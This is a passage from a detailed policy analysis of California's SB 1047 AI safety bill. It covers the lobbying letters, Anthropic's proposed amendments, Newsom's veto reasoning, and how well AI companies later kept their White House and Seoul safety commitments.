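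Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) joined the opposition and repeated the claim about missing guidance almost word for word. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) publicised Lofgren's letter alongside a statement in which academic researchers objected to the "unscientific nature" of forecasting AI risks and assessing dangerous capabilities.

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They wrote that it would create risks for the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved major amendments the same day. On 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who also represented part of Silicon Valley, told the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, that the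 changes were an improvement and that the new public reporting requirements would make AI systems more transparent (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They still opposed the bill, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and noting that researchers disagreed even about the field's scope and definitions.

The two representatives proposed focusing on federal control of the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That might well reduce the danger from these weapons, whether an attacker had help from a person or an AI model. But it would do nothing about cyberattacks or damage a model caused on its own, which the bill also covered.

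Lofgren had also told Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating dangerous weapons. This claim and the one about tests partly undermine each other. If nobody has good tests for dangerous capabilities, the shortage of evidence may mean either that the models are safe or that researchers cannot yet measure the danger.

### What NIST had published and what the bill asked for

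Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August, pointing out that in July NIST had published detailed draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, and that companies had made relevant commitments in Seoul. He admitted that NIST's guidance was not final, but argued that the bill's requirements could develop along with the field because the bill referred to outside standards and industry practice. He also argued that legislators who waited for complete clarity about the standards would never pass anything.

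In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied similarly to the House Democrats on behalf of Encode Justice. He said their claim about NIST was wrong both because NIST had published guidance and because the bill did not require anyone to follow it.

He was right about what the bill required, since under the final text developers only had to "consider" such guidance. Lofgren's description fits an earlier version better. In May, the industry coalition that included SIIA complained about a duty of "incorporating all applicable covered guidance" when nobody could say what would count as best practice. But by 23 July, two weeks before Lofgren wrote, Anthropic was describing a duty to "consider" guidance from state agencies.

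Both sides slightly overstated their case about whether the guidance existed. Lofgren ignored the July draft, and Gandhi did not mention that it was a draft.

Lofgren's stronger argument was about testing. Guidance on managing a risk does not tell a developer whether a particular model is dangerous, and neither Wiener nor Gandhi showed that a standard test for this existed. Their case depended on the bill not needing one, because it required developers to do what was reasonable given what anyone knew how to do at the time.

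That answer became much more convincing on 15 August, when "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" in the bill. A developer can take reasonable care even if the available tests are poor, by using the best of them and holding back when the results are worrying. Lofgren and Eshoo nevertheless repeated the objection on 19 August in nearly the same words.

SB 1047 let developers decide how to carry out their protocols and named no particular method of securing a model or shutting it down, as its supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* stressed. But the bill did prescribe the form of the plan in some detail. Until August, it also required developers to set out before training which specific tests they would run. The sponsors then dropped this requirement, accepting on this point the argument that practice was too young. Calvin explained that testing is iterative and a developer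 might not be able to specify the tests so early.

### Anthropic's deterrence proposal

Anthropic turned the argument into a detailed proposal. Its state and local policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, on 23 July. The letter was marked "support if amended", meaning Anthropic would support the bill only if legislators made all the changes it wanted.

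Anthropic began its letter with two reasons for having a law. It expected AI systems to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it did not think the private sector had "adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively". Meta and the trade associations had conceded neither point. Anthropic then used its own Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence that companies could bear a legal duty to have a plan, since the bill's safety and security protocols resembled frameworks that it and others had already adopted. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that frontier companies should have a plan, be honest about it, and have an incentive to make it work.

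But Anthropic also used the policy to argue against letting the state judge the plan's contents. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting it, and applying it to a first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". The policy was the oldest in the industry but less than a year old. Dempsey called such policies "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices. He also doubted that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models would know which precautions worked.

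Anthropic therefore proposed replacing most pre-harm enforcement with what it called deterrence:

1. A company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to write and publish an SSP, but could decide what to put in it.
2. Before any catastrophe, the state could act only if the company failed to adopt, publish or carry out its SSP, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.
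3. After a catastrophe, the quality of the SSP would count in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. If a defect in the plan had contributed to the disaster, the company would share the liability even if someone else had misused the model.

Dempsey defended the third part by contrasting an AI model with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, no court blames the manufacturer, who could not realistically have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate dangerous uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. Y Combinator had taken the opposite view in its open letter.

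The proposal deals well with the problem of immature standards. Companies can change their plans as they learn, and a court judges a plan only after an incident, when there is at least some evidence about what went wrong. The proposal also discourages companies from publishing empty plans, since these would count against them in court.

The main weakness of liability is that a company can pay only what it has. A developer worth $10 billion would go bankrupt whether a catastrophe cost $20 billion or $200 billion. Liability therefore adds no extra deterrent for the largest disasters, which most need preventing. Some harms also cannot be repaired with money.

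Anthropic saw an advantage in letting honest sceptics choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But most of the peril would fall on other people. The threat of liability will also influence sceptical companies least, because they do not expect a catastrophe.

Pre-harm enforcement avoids these problems, but it needs an official or a judge who can recognise an inadequate plan before anything has gone wrong. The rules might also be mistaken, but relying on liability would mean acting only after harm had occurred.

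### Which proposals the legislature adopted

Anthropic (2024) later described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Wiener said he had accepted some but not all of Anthropic's "very reasonable" amendments, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The table compares the company's main requests with the final text.

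| What Anthropic asked for | Did the final bill include it? |
|---|---|
| Count the quality of the SSP towards reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing agency took over some of its work and would write binding rules for auditors |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Yes |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Have developers publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with the Division | Yes, with the full version open to the Attorney General |
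| Limit action before harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent risks | Partly: the main penalties required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions could cover any violation |
| Ask for less detail about tests before training | Partly: developers would record the tests before release, still in enough detail for others to repeat them |
| Drop identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | No |
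| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No: 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees reporting false statements or breaches of the SSP | No |
| Drop the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

Anthropic got most of what it wanted on penalties and the new regulator, but much less on the bill's continuing duties. The final bill was weaker than Anthropic's proposal in one respect. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company simply for having no safety and security protocol or for lying about one. Under the final text, the state could have sought an injunction then, but usually not a penalty.

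In other respects the bill was still stricter than Anthropic wanted. It kept mandatory annual audits, and the August amendments made the state's rules for auditors binding.

Anthropic was not responsible for every change on the list. Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury provision, and Calvin attributed the end of uniform pricing to complaints from startups as well as larger companies. The clause on the quality of the SSP is the most distinctive sign of Anthropic's influence. The company had asked for that quality to be "a factor" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and the legislature listed it first among the factors.

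Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance". He still opposed the bill, and thought that Wiener had appeased a couple of leading companies while doing little for universities and open-source developers. The change from assurance to care was surely more than optics, but Wald was right that Anthropic's requests concerned a large developer's problems. None of them dealt with whether a university laboratory could still count on free access to the best open models.

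### The letter to Newsom

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was "not certain of this". He did not ask Newsom to sign it. OpenAI, whose framework was rather similar to Anthropic's, wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill.

The first benefit Amodei listed was the duty to publish an SSP and be honest about it. He wrote that some companies still had no such policy, that others had been vague about theirs, and that "nothing prevents companies from making misleading statements" about their plans or test results. "Nothing" is probably too strong, because general laws against deceptive business practices might have covered some false claims. But no law required companies to publish their plans or results, and he noted that the public and lawmakers had no way to check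 whether companies were following their plans.

Anthropic told the governor that voluntary frameworks were incomplete and that outsiders could not verify them. Because Anthropic had written the first such framework, it had a strong incentive to present them favourably, so its statement is strong evidence against the argument that existing commitments were enough.

Anthropic wanted more than openness. Amodei wrote that if the law only required companies to publish their plans, they could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. He also wanted "harder incentives", which he said could come from liability, private regulators or insurance rules.

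Amodei thought the youth of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", but also a reason to push companies to invest in safety research instead of putting everything into more powerful models. A court would consider a company's SSP when deciding whether it was liable, so the company would have a financial motive to find out which precautions worked. Lofgren wanted to legislate only after the science had developed, while Amodei argued that legislation would help develop it.

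Amodei thought that serious misuse of AI could come in as little as one to three years, and that best practices might be settled enough for detailed rules in as little as two to three. If both estimates were right, waiting for settled practices looked risky because serious misuse could come first. He concluded that regulation should be very adaptable, for example by requiring companies to have a safety process without dictating what was in it. He agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

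He still had some objections. The audits worried him most, because auditors would have to judge whether a developer had met the open-ended standard of reasonable care, under binding rules that a state agency had not yet written. He called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach". He also regretted that legislators had kept the 72-hour deadline, the customer checks and the broad whistleblower protections. But he thought the resulting burdens were "likely to be manageable" if state officials were sensible about them.

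### Did Anthropic weaken the bill or help it?

One reading of these letters is that Anthropic used its framework to weaken the bill. It cited ambiguities in its own policy as a reason that officials should not enforce the contents of any company's policy. It asked for a law that would let it keep writing its own rules without review by a new regulator. Legislators then removed the new regulator and most of the penalties that could apply before harm occurred. These were the parts of the bill most likely to make a company fix a bad plan in time.

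The immaturity of the science also does not easily explain some of the requests, most clearly the narrower whistleblower clause. Under that clause, an employee who thought a model was dangerous would have had no new protection for saying so if the company had followed its SSP and had not lied. Yet warnings from inside a company that is following its plan are especially valuable when nobody is sure what a good plan looks like. Anthropic said it worried that employees might leak trade secrets over matters unrelated to catastrophic risk, but the bill protected only disclosures to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

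Although Wiener gave up a good deal of enforcement, Anthropic did not endorse the bill. It had promised its support only if legislators made every change it requested, and they made about half of them. Anthropic instead said that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs.

The other reading is that Anthropic used its framework to show that a binding duty was feasible. It told legislators from experience that the burden was reasonable, while other companies were calling the bill unworkable. After the amendments, Amodei told Newsom that compliance was probably feasible "for companies like ours". Anthropic also asked to bear a share of the liability when someone else misused its model, which the rest of the industry feared. If Anthropic had wanted no law, it could have joined OpenAI and Meta in opposing the bill, and it would have had no need to tell the governor that voluntary frameworks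 had gaps.

Commercial interest fits both readings, so it does not settle the matter. A company with a detailed framework stood to gain from a law that bound its rivals, but also from keeping control over the contents of its own plan.

Each reading is right about a different part of the bill. Anthropic's experience strengthened the case for requiring a safety plan but weakened the case for having officials judge it, and legislators partly accepted both points. The first reading goes too far if it implies that Anthropic was trying to avoid a binding law, since even Anthropic's own proposal would have created duties that no company then had. But the resulting changes did weaken the bill, mainly by reducing the state's power to act before a disaster.

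Anthropic's conduct the following year fits the second reading somewhat better. The company became the first large AI company to back Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which was closer to what Anthropic had proposed, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

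## What Newsom's veto message says about voluntary measures

By September 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had offered Newsom the leading companies' existing safety commitments as a reason to veto the bill. Newsom (2024) did not give this reason in his veto message, and he did not mention the companies' safety frameworks, the White House voluntary commitments or the Seoul commitments. The message therefore provides no support for the claim that he vetoed the bill because voluntary frameworks were enough.

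Newsom's written objections concerned the bill's criteria for which models to regulate and the evidence behind it, and he promised to keep working on legislation. He may have had other reasons that he left out.

### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom wrote that the key question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by "the system's actual risks". SB 1047 used cost and computing power, so in his view it neglected smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

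Newsom was right that the bill would have missed some dangerous models. Under the bill, an agency would have updated the computing thresholds to target models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold. A model that was cheap to train would therefore have escaped the bill's main duties, however strong the evidence that it was dangerous. This gap might well have grown. Ashwinee Panda, an AI researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, expected small models to gain many dangerous capabilities as more developers took up distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one.

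Newsom's contrast between size and actual risk was less fair. The bill used size only to decide which developers had to investigate their models. After that, their duties depended largely on the risk. They needed security appropriate to the danger, and had to withhold the model only if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer of a huge but harmless model would still have had to pay for audits and paperwork, but could have released the model.

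Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. A news report that Mowshowitz quotes gives the example that a small model may handle medical records while a large one does customer service.

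None of the developer's main duties depended on where anyone deployed the model, but the bill did not regulate functions, basic or otherwise. The developer would have assessed the model as a whole instead of each use, and a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill.

The disagreement was over where to intervene. Rules on deployment can work for a hospital, which has a reputation and a licence to protect, but they are much less useful against someone who wants to build a weapon with a general-purpose model. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the bill, gave the example of al-Qaeda fine-tuning one of Meta's models and asked whether the group would comply with California's regulations. Newsom did not explain how rules on deployment would deal with such a case.

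Newsom feared that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", but he offered no evidence of how the public would react. The bill included one precaution against complacency among officials by requiring each developer's annual statement of compliance to assess the risk that following its safety and security protocol would not prevent a critical harm. Newsom's worry also applies to the companies' voluntary frameworks, which remained after the veto. Because these were not enforceable, anyone who mistook them for effective regulation would have been more misled than someone who trusted SB 1047.

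Finally, Newsom refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but it presumably means measuring how quickly models have improved and estimating how capable they will become. The bill's legislative findings cite no such study and state only that future AI "may" have the potential to create new threats to public safety.

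Yet the bill did provide for new evidence by requiring developers to review their SSPs every year in light of changes in capabilities and industry practice, and the agency to consider the scientific literature when it updated the thresholds. It is also unclear why a developer should need a forecast for the whole field before testing its own model. The missing analysis was a better argument against the particular threshold than against requiring a safety plan.

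### AISI's guidance and the state's risk analyses

Newsom came closest to relying on non-binding measures when he listed expert work already under way. He wrote that AISI was developing guidance on national security risks and that state agencies were analysing how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure. Neither effort imposed duties on developers. One could take the passage to mean that California should let the experts finish before it legislated, as the trade associations had asked.

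But Newsom wrote that the purpose of this work was to "inform policymakers", and that similar efforts had already led to more than a dozen bills he had signed. In his account, guidance is a step towards law. This was an odd reason to reject SB 1047, because the bill would have given AISI's guidance some legal weight.

Other passages are even harder to read as support for self-regulation. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote, "Safety protocols must be adopted." That sentence alone would fit a voluntary framework, because he did not specify who must adopt the protocols or whether the law should compel it. But in the next sentence he called for "clear and enforceable" consequences, which fits one much less well.

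Those consequences were for "bad actors", however, and it is not obvious whom Newsom meant. Three weeks earlier, the California Chamber of Commerce had used the same term for people who misuse a model, not for the company that built it. Newsom may also have meant careless developers, but he did not commit to punishing them.

Newsom was clearer about the state's role. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided that it rested on evidence. He also disagreed with anyone who thought California had no part in regulating national security risks from AI. That view was one of the opponents' main reasons for wanting a veto, and OpenAI had argued almost exactly that in its letter against the bill.

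### How the message compares with the opposition letters

Some of Newsom's objections resemble those in the letters. The Chamber's coalition had written to him on 6 September that the bill "continues to fixate on computing power and cost rather than capability". The coalition called the definition of a covered model too broad, but also too narrow because developers of cheaper models could continue unchecked. It also complained that the bill regulated the development of AI instead of its uses.

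The coalition urged Newsom to reject SB 1047 for doing too little about small models, although it is hard to believe its members wanted a bill that covered more companies. Alexander later wrote that nobody wanted to reject the bill for that reason.

The veto message's wording more closely matches Zoe Lofgren's letter to Wiener of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. Lofgren wrote that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words to describe the purpose of AISI's guidance. Both also used the phrase "still in its infancy", Lofgren about the science of AI safety and Newsom about the technology itself.

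| | Chamber coalition, 6 September | Lofgren, 7 August | Newsom, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and computing threshold | Wrong measure, too broad and too narrow | Not discussed | Wrong measure, misses small models |
| White House commitments | Many members supported them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Guidance from NIST and AISI | Possible basis for action in 2025 | "does not yet exist" | Under way, and useful to policymakers |
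| Open-source models | Bill would prevent releases of large ones | Bill would discourage releases | Not mentioned |
| Harms such as deepfakes | Not discussed | Bill largely ignores them | Other bills he signed deal with them |
| What California should do | Leave the lead to Washington, perhaps act next year | Put the bill aside for further study | Find a better approach, perhaps alone |

This overlap does not prove influence. Lofgren addressed her letter to Wiener, although she and other House Democrats also wrote to Newsom. A phrase like "demonstrable risks" can also spread through a debate without anyone copying it from a particular page. The coalition opened its letter by quoting Newsom's own warning against over-regulation. Lobbyists try to tell a governor what he is already inclined to believe, so the similarities may show only that they understood him well. The coalition told Newsom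 that California had 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he put the number at 32, which counts slightly against direct copying.

### What Newsom said before the veto

Newsom had spoken about the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. He was worried about its "chilling effect" on AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. He was also considering which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, a distinction Lofgren had drawn too. He described some other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical". The law firm Covington & Burling quotes him as particularly concerned about the effect on "the open source community".

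Newsom presented the decision as difficult. *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that he had watched two AI experts argue backstage over whether he should sign. He told the newspaper that with a bill like this, the result "depends on who the last person on the call was".

Observers took the remarks about a chilling effect as a strong sign of a veto. According to Mowshowitz, the implied chance that the bill would become law fell from 46 to 20 percent that day on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. But in the veto message, Newsom mentioned the danger to innovation only briefly and didn't mention open source. He had publicly shifted his emphasis from the burden the bill might place on developers to the dangerous models it might miss.

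### What he announced with it

Newsom announced the veto with a plan for further work. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, would help lead an effort to develop "workable guardrails", along with Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their task included the trajectory analysis he had found missing, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024).

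Li was a controversial choice. She had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Teri Olle, whose organisation Economic Security California co-sponsored the bill, called it "ironic" to put outspoken opponents in charge of designing safeguards. Li replied that it would be ironic to leave out the experts who were building AI.

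The governor's office also listed 17 AI bills that Newsom had signed in the previous 30 days. Some put binding duties on AI developers. AB 2013 requires them to publish information about their training data, and SB 942 requires some of them to offer tools for detecting AI-generated content. These laws have little to do with catastrophic risk, but they are evidence against the idea that Newsom preferred to let AI companies regulate themselves.

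A third bill, SB 896, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to study how AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. The office was already working with frontier AI companies on risks to the energy system. That work is the closest either the announcement or the message comes to relying on developers' cooperation for safety, but SB 896 makes the state responsible for the analysis.

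### Other explanations for the veto

Many observers doubted that Newsom had given his real reasons. The best-supported alternative explanation was economic, because Newsom had offered it himself at Dreamforce. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, pointed out that the technology industry causes the biggest swings in California's income tax revenue (White and Korte, 2024, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, Politico). The state had recently gone from a huge surplus to a deficit, and she thought he was unlikely to sign a bill that the industry opposed.

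Others blamed lobbying. *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), an article in Jacobin by the journalist Garrison Lovely, attributes the veto to an industry "pressure campaign". The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, though this covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom defeat an attempt to remove him from office. One was Ron Conway, who later opposed the bill. Alexander suspected that Newsom was repaying Conway, but his account relies on anonymous sources who had supported SB 1047. The donations show that wealthy opponents could probably get a hearing, but not that Newsom vetoed the bill in return for their money.

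Support from senior Democrats made the veto less politically risky for Newsom. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House and an ally of his, opposed the bill and praised him less than an hour after the veto. White and Korte reported that many people thought she wanted to weaken Wiener, who hoped to succeed her in Congress and might have to run against her daughter. That motive might explain why Pelosi intervened, but it does less to explain why Newsom agreed with her.

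Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, pointed to Newsom's own ambitions, telling White and Korte that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for anyone planning to run for president. But those ambitions could also have given him a reason to sign the bill. In a poll that a critic of the bill had helped to word, 62 percent supported SB 1047 and 25 percent opposed it, according to Mowshowitz, who conceded that few voters had thought much about the issue.

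Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, offered a less cynical explanation in KQED's *California Blinks*. He suggested that Newsom could not judge the technical arguments with confidence, heard many people in the industry call the bill dangerous, and decided that a veto was safer.

Newsom's record with the industry was mixed. He had twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in self-driving trucks, but in September 2024 he signed limits on "addictive feeds" for children despite opposition from technology trade groups. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, said he rejected "the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry".

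Each of these explanations could be true even if Newsom did not think voluntary frameworks were good enough. The coalition argued to him in its letter that they were, and lobbyists may have made the same argument in private, but there is no public evidence that it persuaded him.

### How supporters and opponents read the veto

Wiener brought the voluntary commitments back into the discussion on the day of the veto, calling them "admirable" but saying that they "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). This did not rebut Newsom's message, since Newsom had not claimed otherwise, but it was a largely accurate description of what the veto left in place. The law firm Crowell's summary, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, likewise concluded that developers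 would have to "self-regulate" until a new bill passed.

Wiener went further, saying the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". But Kohler and Klaus (2024) pointed out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the companies were still subject to ordinary negligence law. Kohler and Klaus, who worked at the think tank that Cuéllar led, called voluntary commitments "steps in the right direction" but thought the state should still require a minimum of transparency and diligence.

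Wiener also accused Newsom of contradicting himself by complaining that the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. Both complaints can be true, because a badly chosen threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But Newsom could have asked for a better threshold, and Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with Wiener's while the bill was going through the legislature.

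Mowshowitz made a similar objection more bluntly. He did not believe that Newsom would have been more likely to sign a bill that also covered small models, and he noted that Newsom had worried about a chilling effect less than two weeks earlier. He also found it hard to reconcile the sentence about safety protocols with the veto of a bill whose main purpose was to require them.

A commenter in an online forum discussion, *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, thought that such critics had misread the message. On this reading, Newsom objected to using size as the test at all and wanted rules that depended on how people used AI, rather than thinking the bill was too weak. This makes better sense of the message because it connects his complaints about small models and about deployment in one argument. The argument still has the problem of users who ignore the rules.

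Some opponents of SB 1047 disliked that alternative too. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised the bill, was alarmed because he believed Newsom meant at least some of what he wrote. California already required anyone seeking a state contract to document all their uses of generative AI, and Ball feared that similar paperwork would spread across the economy.

Supporters of the veto praised it for different reasons. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism", according to Roll Call. Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although his message had criticised the bill for leaving small models alone. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, came closer to defending Newsom's reasoning. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, he quoted the line about demonstrable risks and agreed that regulation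 should follow the evidence. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren said the same, but repeated that AI safety was a federal matter, a point on which Newsom had just disagreed with her.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took Newsom at his word. He welcomed the governor's interest in finding the right rules, and said that the core of SB 1047, meaningful safety policies and some way to check compliance with them, was a prerequisite for a thriving AI industry. Alexander, by contrast, expected nothing from the new advisers. The advisers published their report in June 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). On 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom's office announced that he had signed SB 53.

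## What became of the commitments and federal programmes cited against the bill

Opponents of SB 1047 expected companies to keep their promises and the federal government to continue addressing the same risks. Most of the leading developers did publish the frameworks they had promised, but several later loosened the parts that could have restricted them most. The expectation about the federal government failed sooner, when President Trump revoked the main binding measure opponents had cited, less than four months after Newsom's veto.

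### How signatories scored on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned the point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

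The researchers used evidence published up to 31 December 2024, so the scores roughly reflect the situation at the time of the veto. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13.

The average understates the scores of the companies SB 1047 targeted, because it includes firms such as Adobe and Salesforce that were unlikely to train a covered model. The six highest scorers averaged 74 percent, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI.

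Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, which SB 1047 would also have required. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues report the average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent fits their other results, because with eleven companies at zero and none earning all three points, the average could not have exceeded 21 percent. Some of the zeros matter little, since several signatories mostly used other companies' models and had few weights of their own to protect.

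Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and they earned it through their testing agreements with AISI. On this measure the two companies were exceptions among leading firms, although SIIA and CTA had implied to Newsom that they were typical.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and companies had good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scoring was also lenient in places, giving full marks for watermarking to companies that made no audio or image models. The scores do not show whether a company acted because of its pledge or would have done the same anyway.

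Wang and colleagues blamed much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments, because the White House had created no way to monitor them. So in 2024, neither supporters nor opponents of the bill could have shown from public evidence whether the companies were keeping all their promises.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to judge because they had a deadline, the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025.

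A month after the summit, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten came from the sixteen original signatories, including a draft from xAI. The other two came from later signatories, Magic and the chipmaker Nvidia. Of the other six original signatories, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing.

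The total changed little during the rest of the year. By November there were twenty signatories, and eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked each framework against the Seoul commitments and found that ten of the sixteen companies had missed at least one component, among them Meta, xAI and Mistral. It gave six companies an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, summarises the same results as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short. "Fully met" is generous, because the highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies.

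This result still partly supports the case made by SB 1047's opponents. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their first frameworks within five months of the veto, although no law required them to. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk.

xAI's document was much weaker. xAI (2025) published a draft on the day of the deadline and applied it only to future models "not currently in development". It had not yet chosen its risk thresholds, so the draft lists placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology. The company admitted that its plans for preventing loss of control were "not yet fully developed", and promised an updated version within three months. xAI (2025) dated the finished framework 20 August, more than three months after that second deadline.

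### Models released before their safety reports

Between xAI's draft framework and its finished one, two companies released leading models without the model cards, or system cards, that people expected. These documents describe what a new model can do and how the developer tested it for danger.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free on 25 March 2025 but published no information about safety testing that day. A Google product head told a reporter that the company considered the release "experimental", according to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Fortune (2025) concluded in April that Google had broken its White House pledge to report on major new models.

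Google published a fuller, 17-page report on 28 April, in which it found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, according to TIME. Sixty British lawmakers later signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside experts.

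Whether this was a breach depends on how one interprets the pledges. The Seoul signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, but not to do so on the day of release, so Google's best defence was that it eventually published the report. Its "experimental" label is a poor defence, because a model that anyone can use creates much the same risks whatever its developer calls it. Outsiders also cannot use a report that comes a month late to object before the release.

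xAI went further by releasing Grok 4 in July without any system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI had never signed the White House commitments, but in Seoul it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". Nolan noted that OpenAI had also released models before their system cards, though most leading developers had published some safety information for their most powerful models.

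These cases show that companies sometimes failed to keep a promise, or interpreted it loosely, when they wanted to release a model, but not that either model was unsafe. The companies faced only criticism from the press and politicians.

It is even harder to know whether companies followed their frameworks in private. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. They added that low scores might be natural in such a young field.

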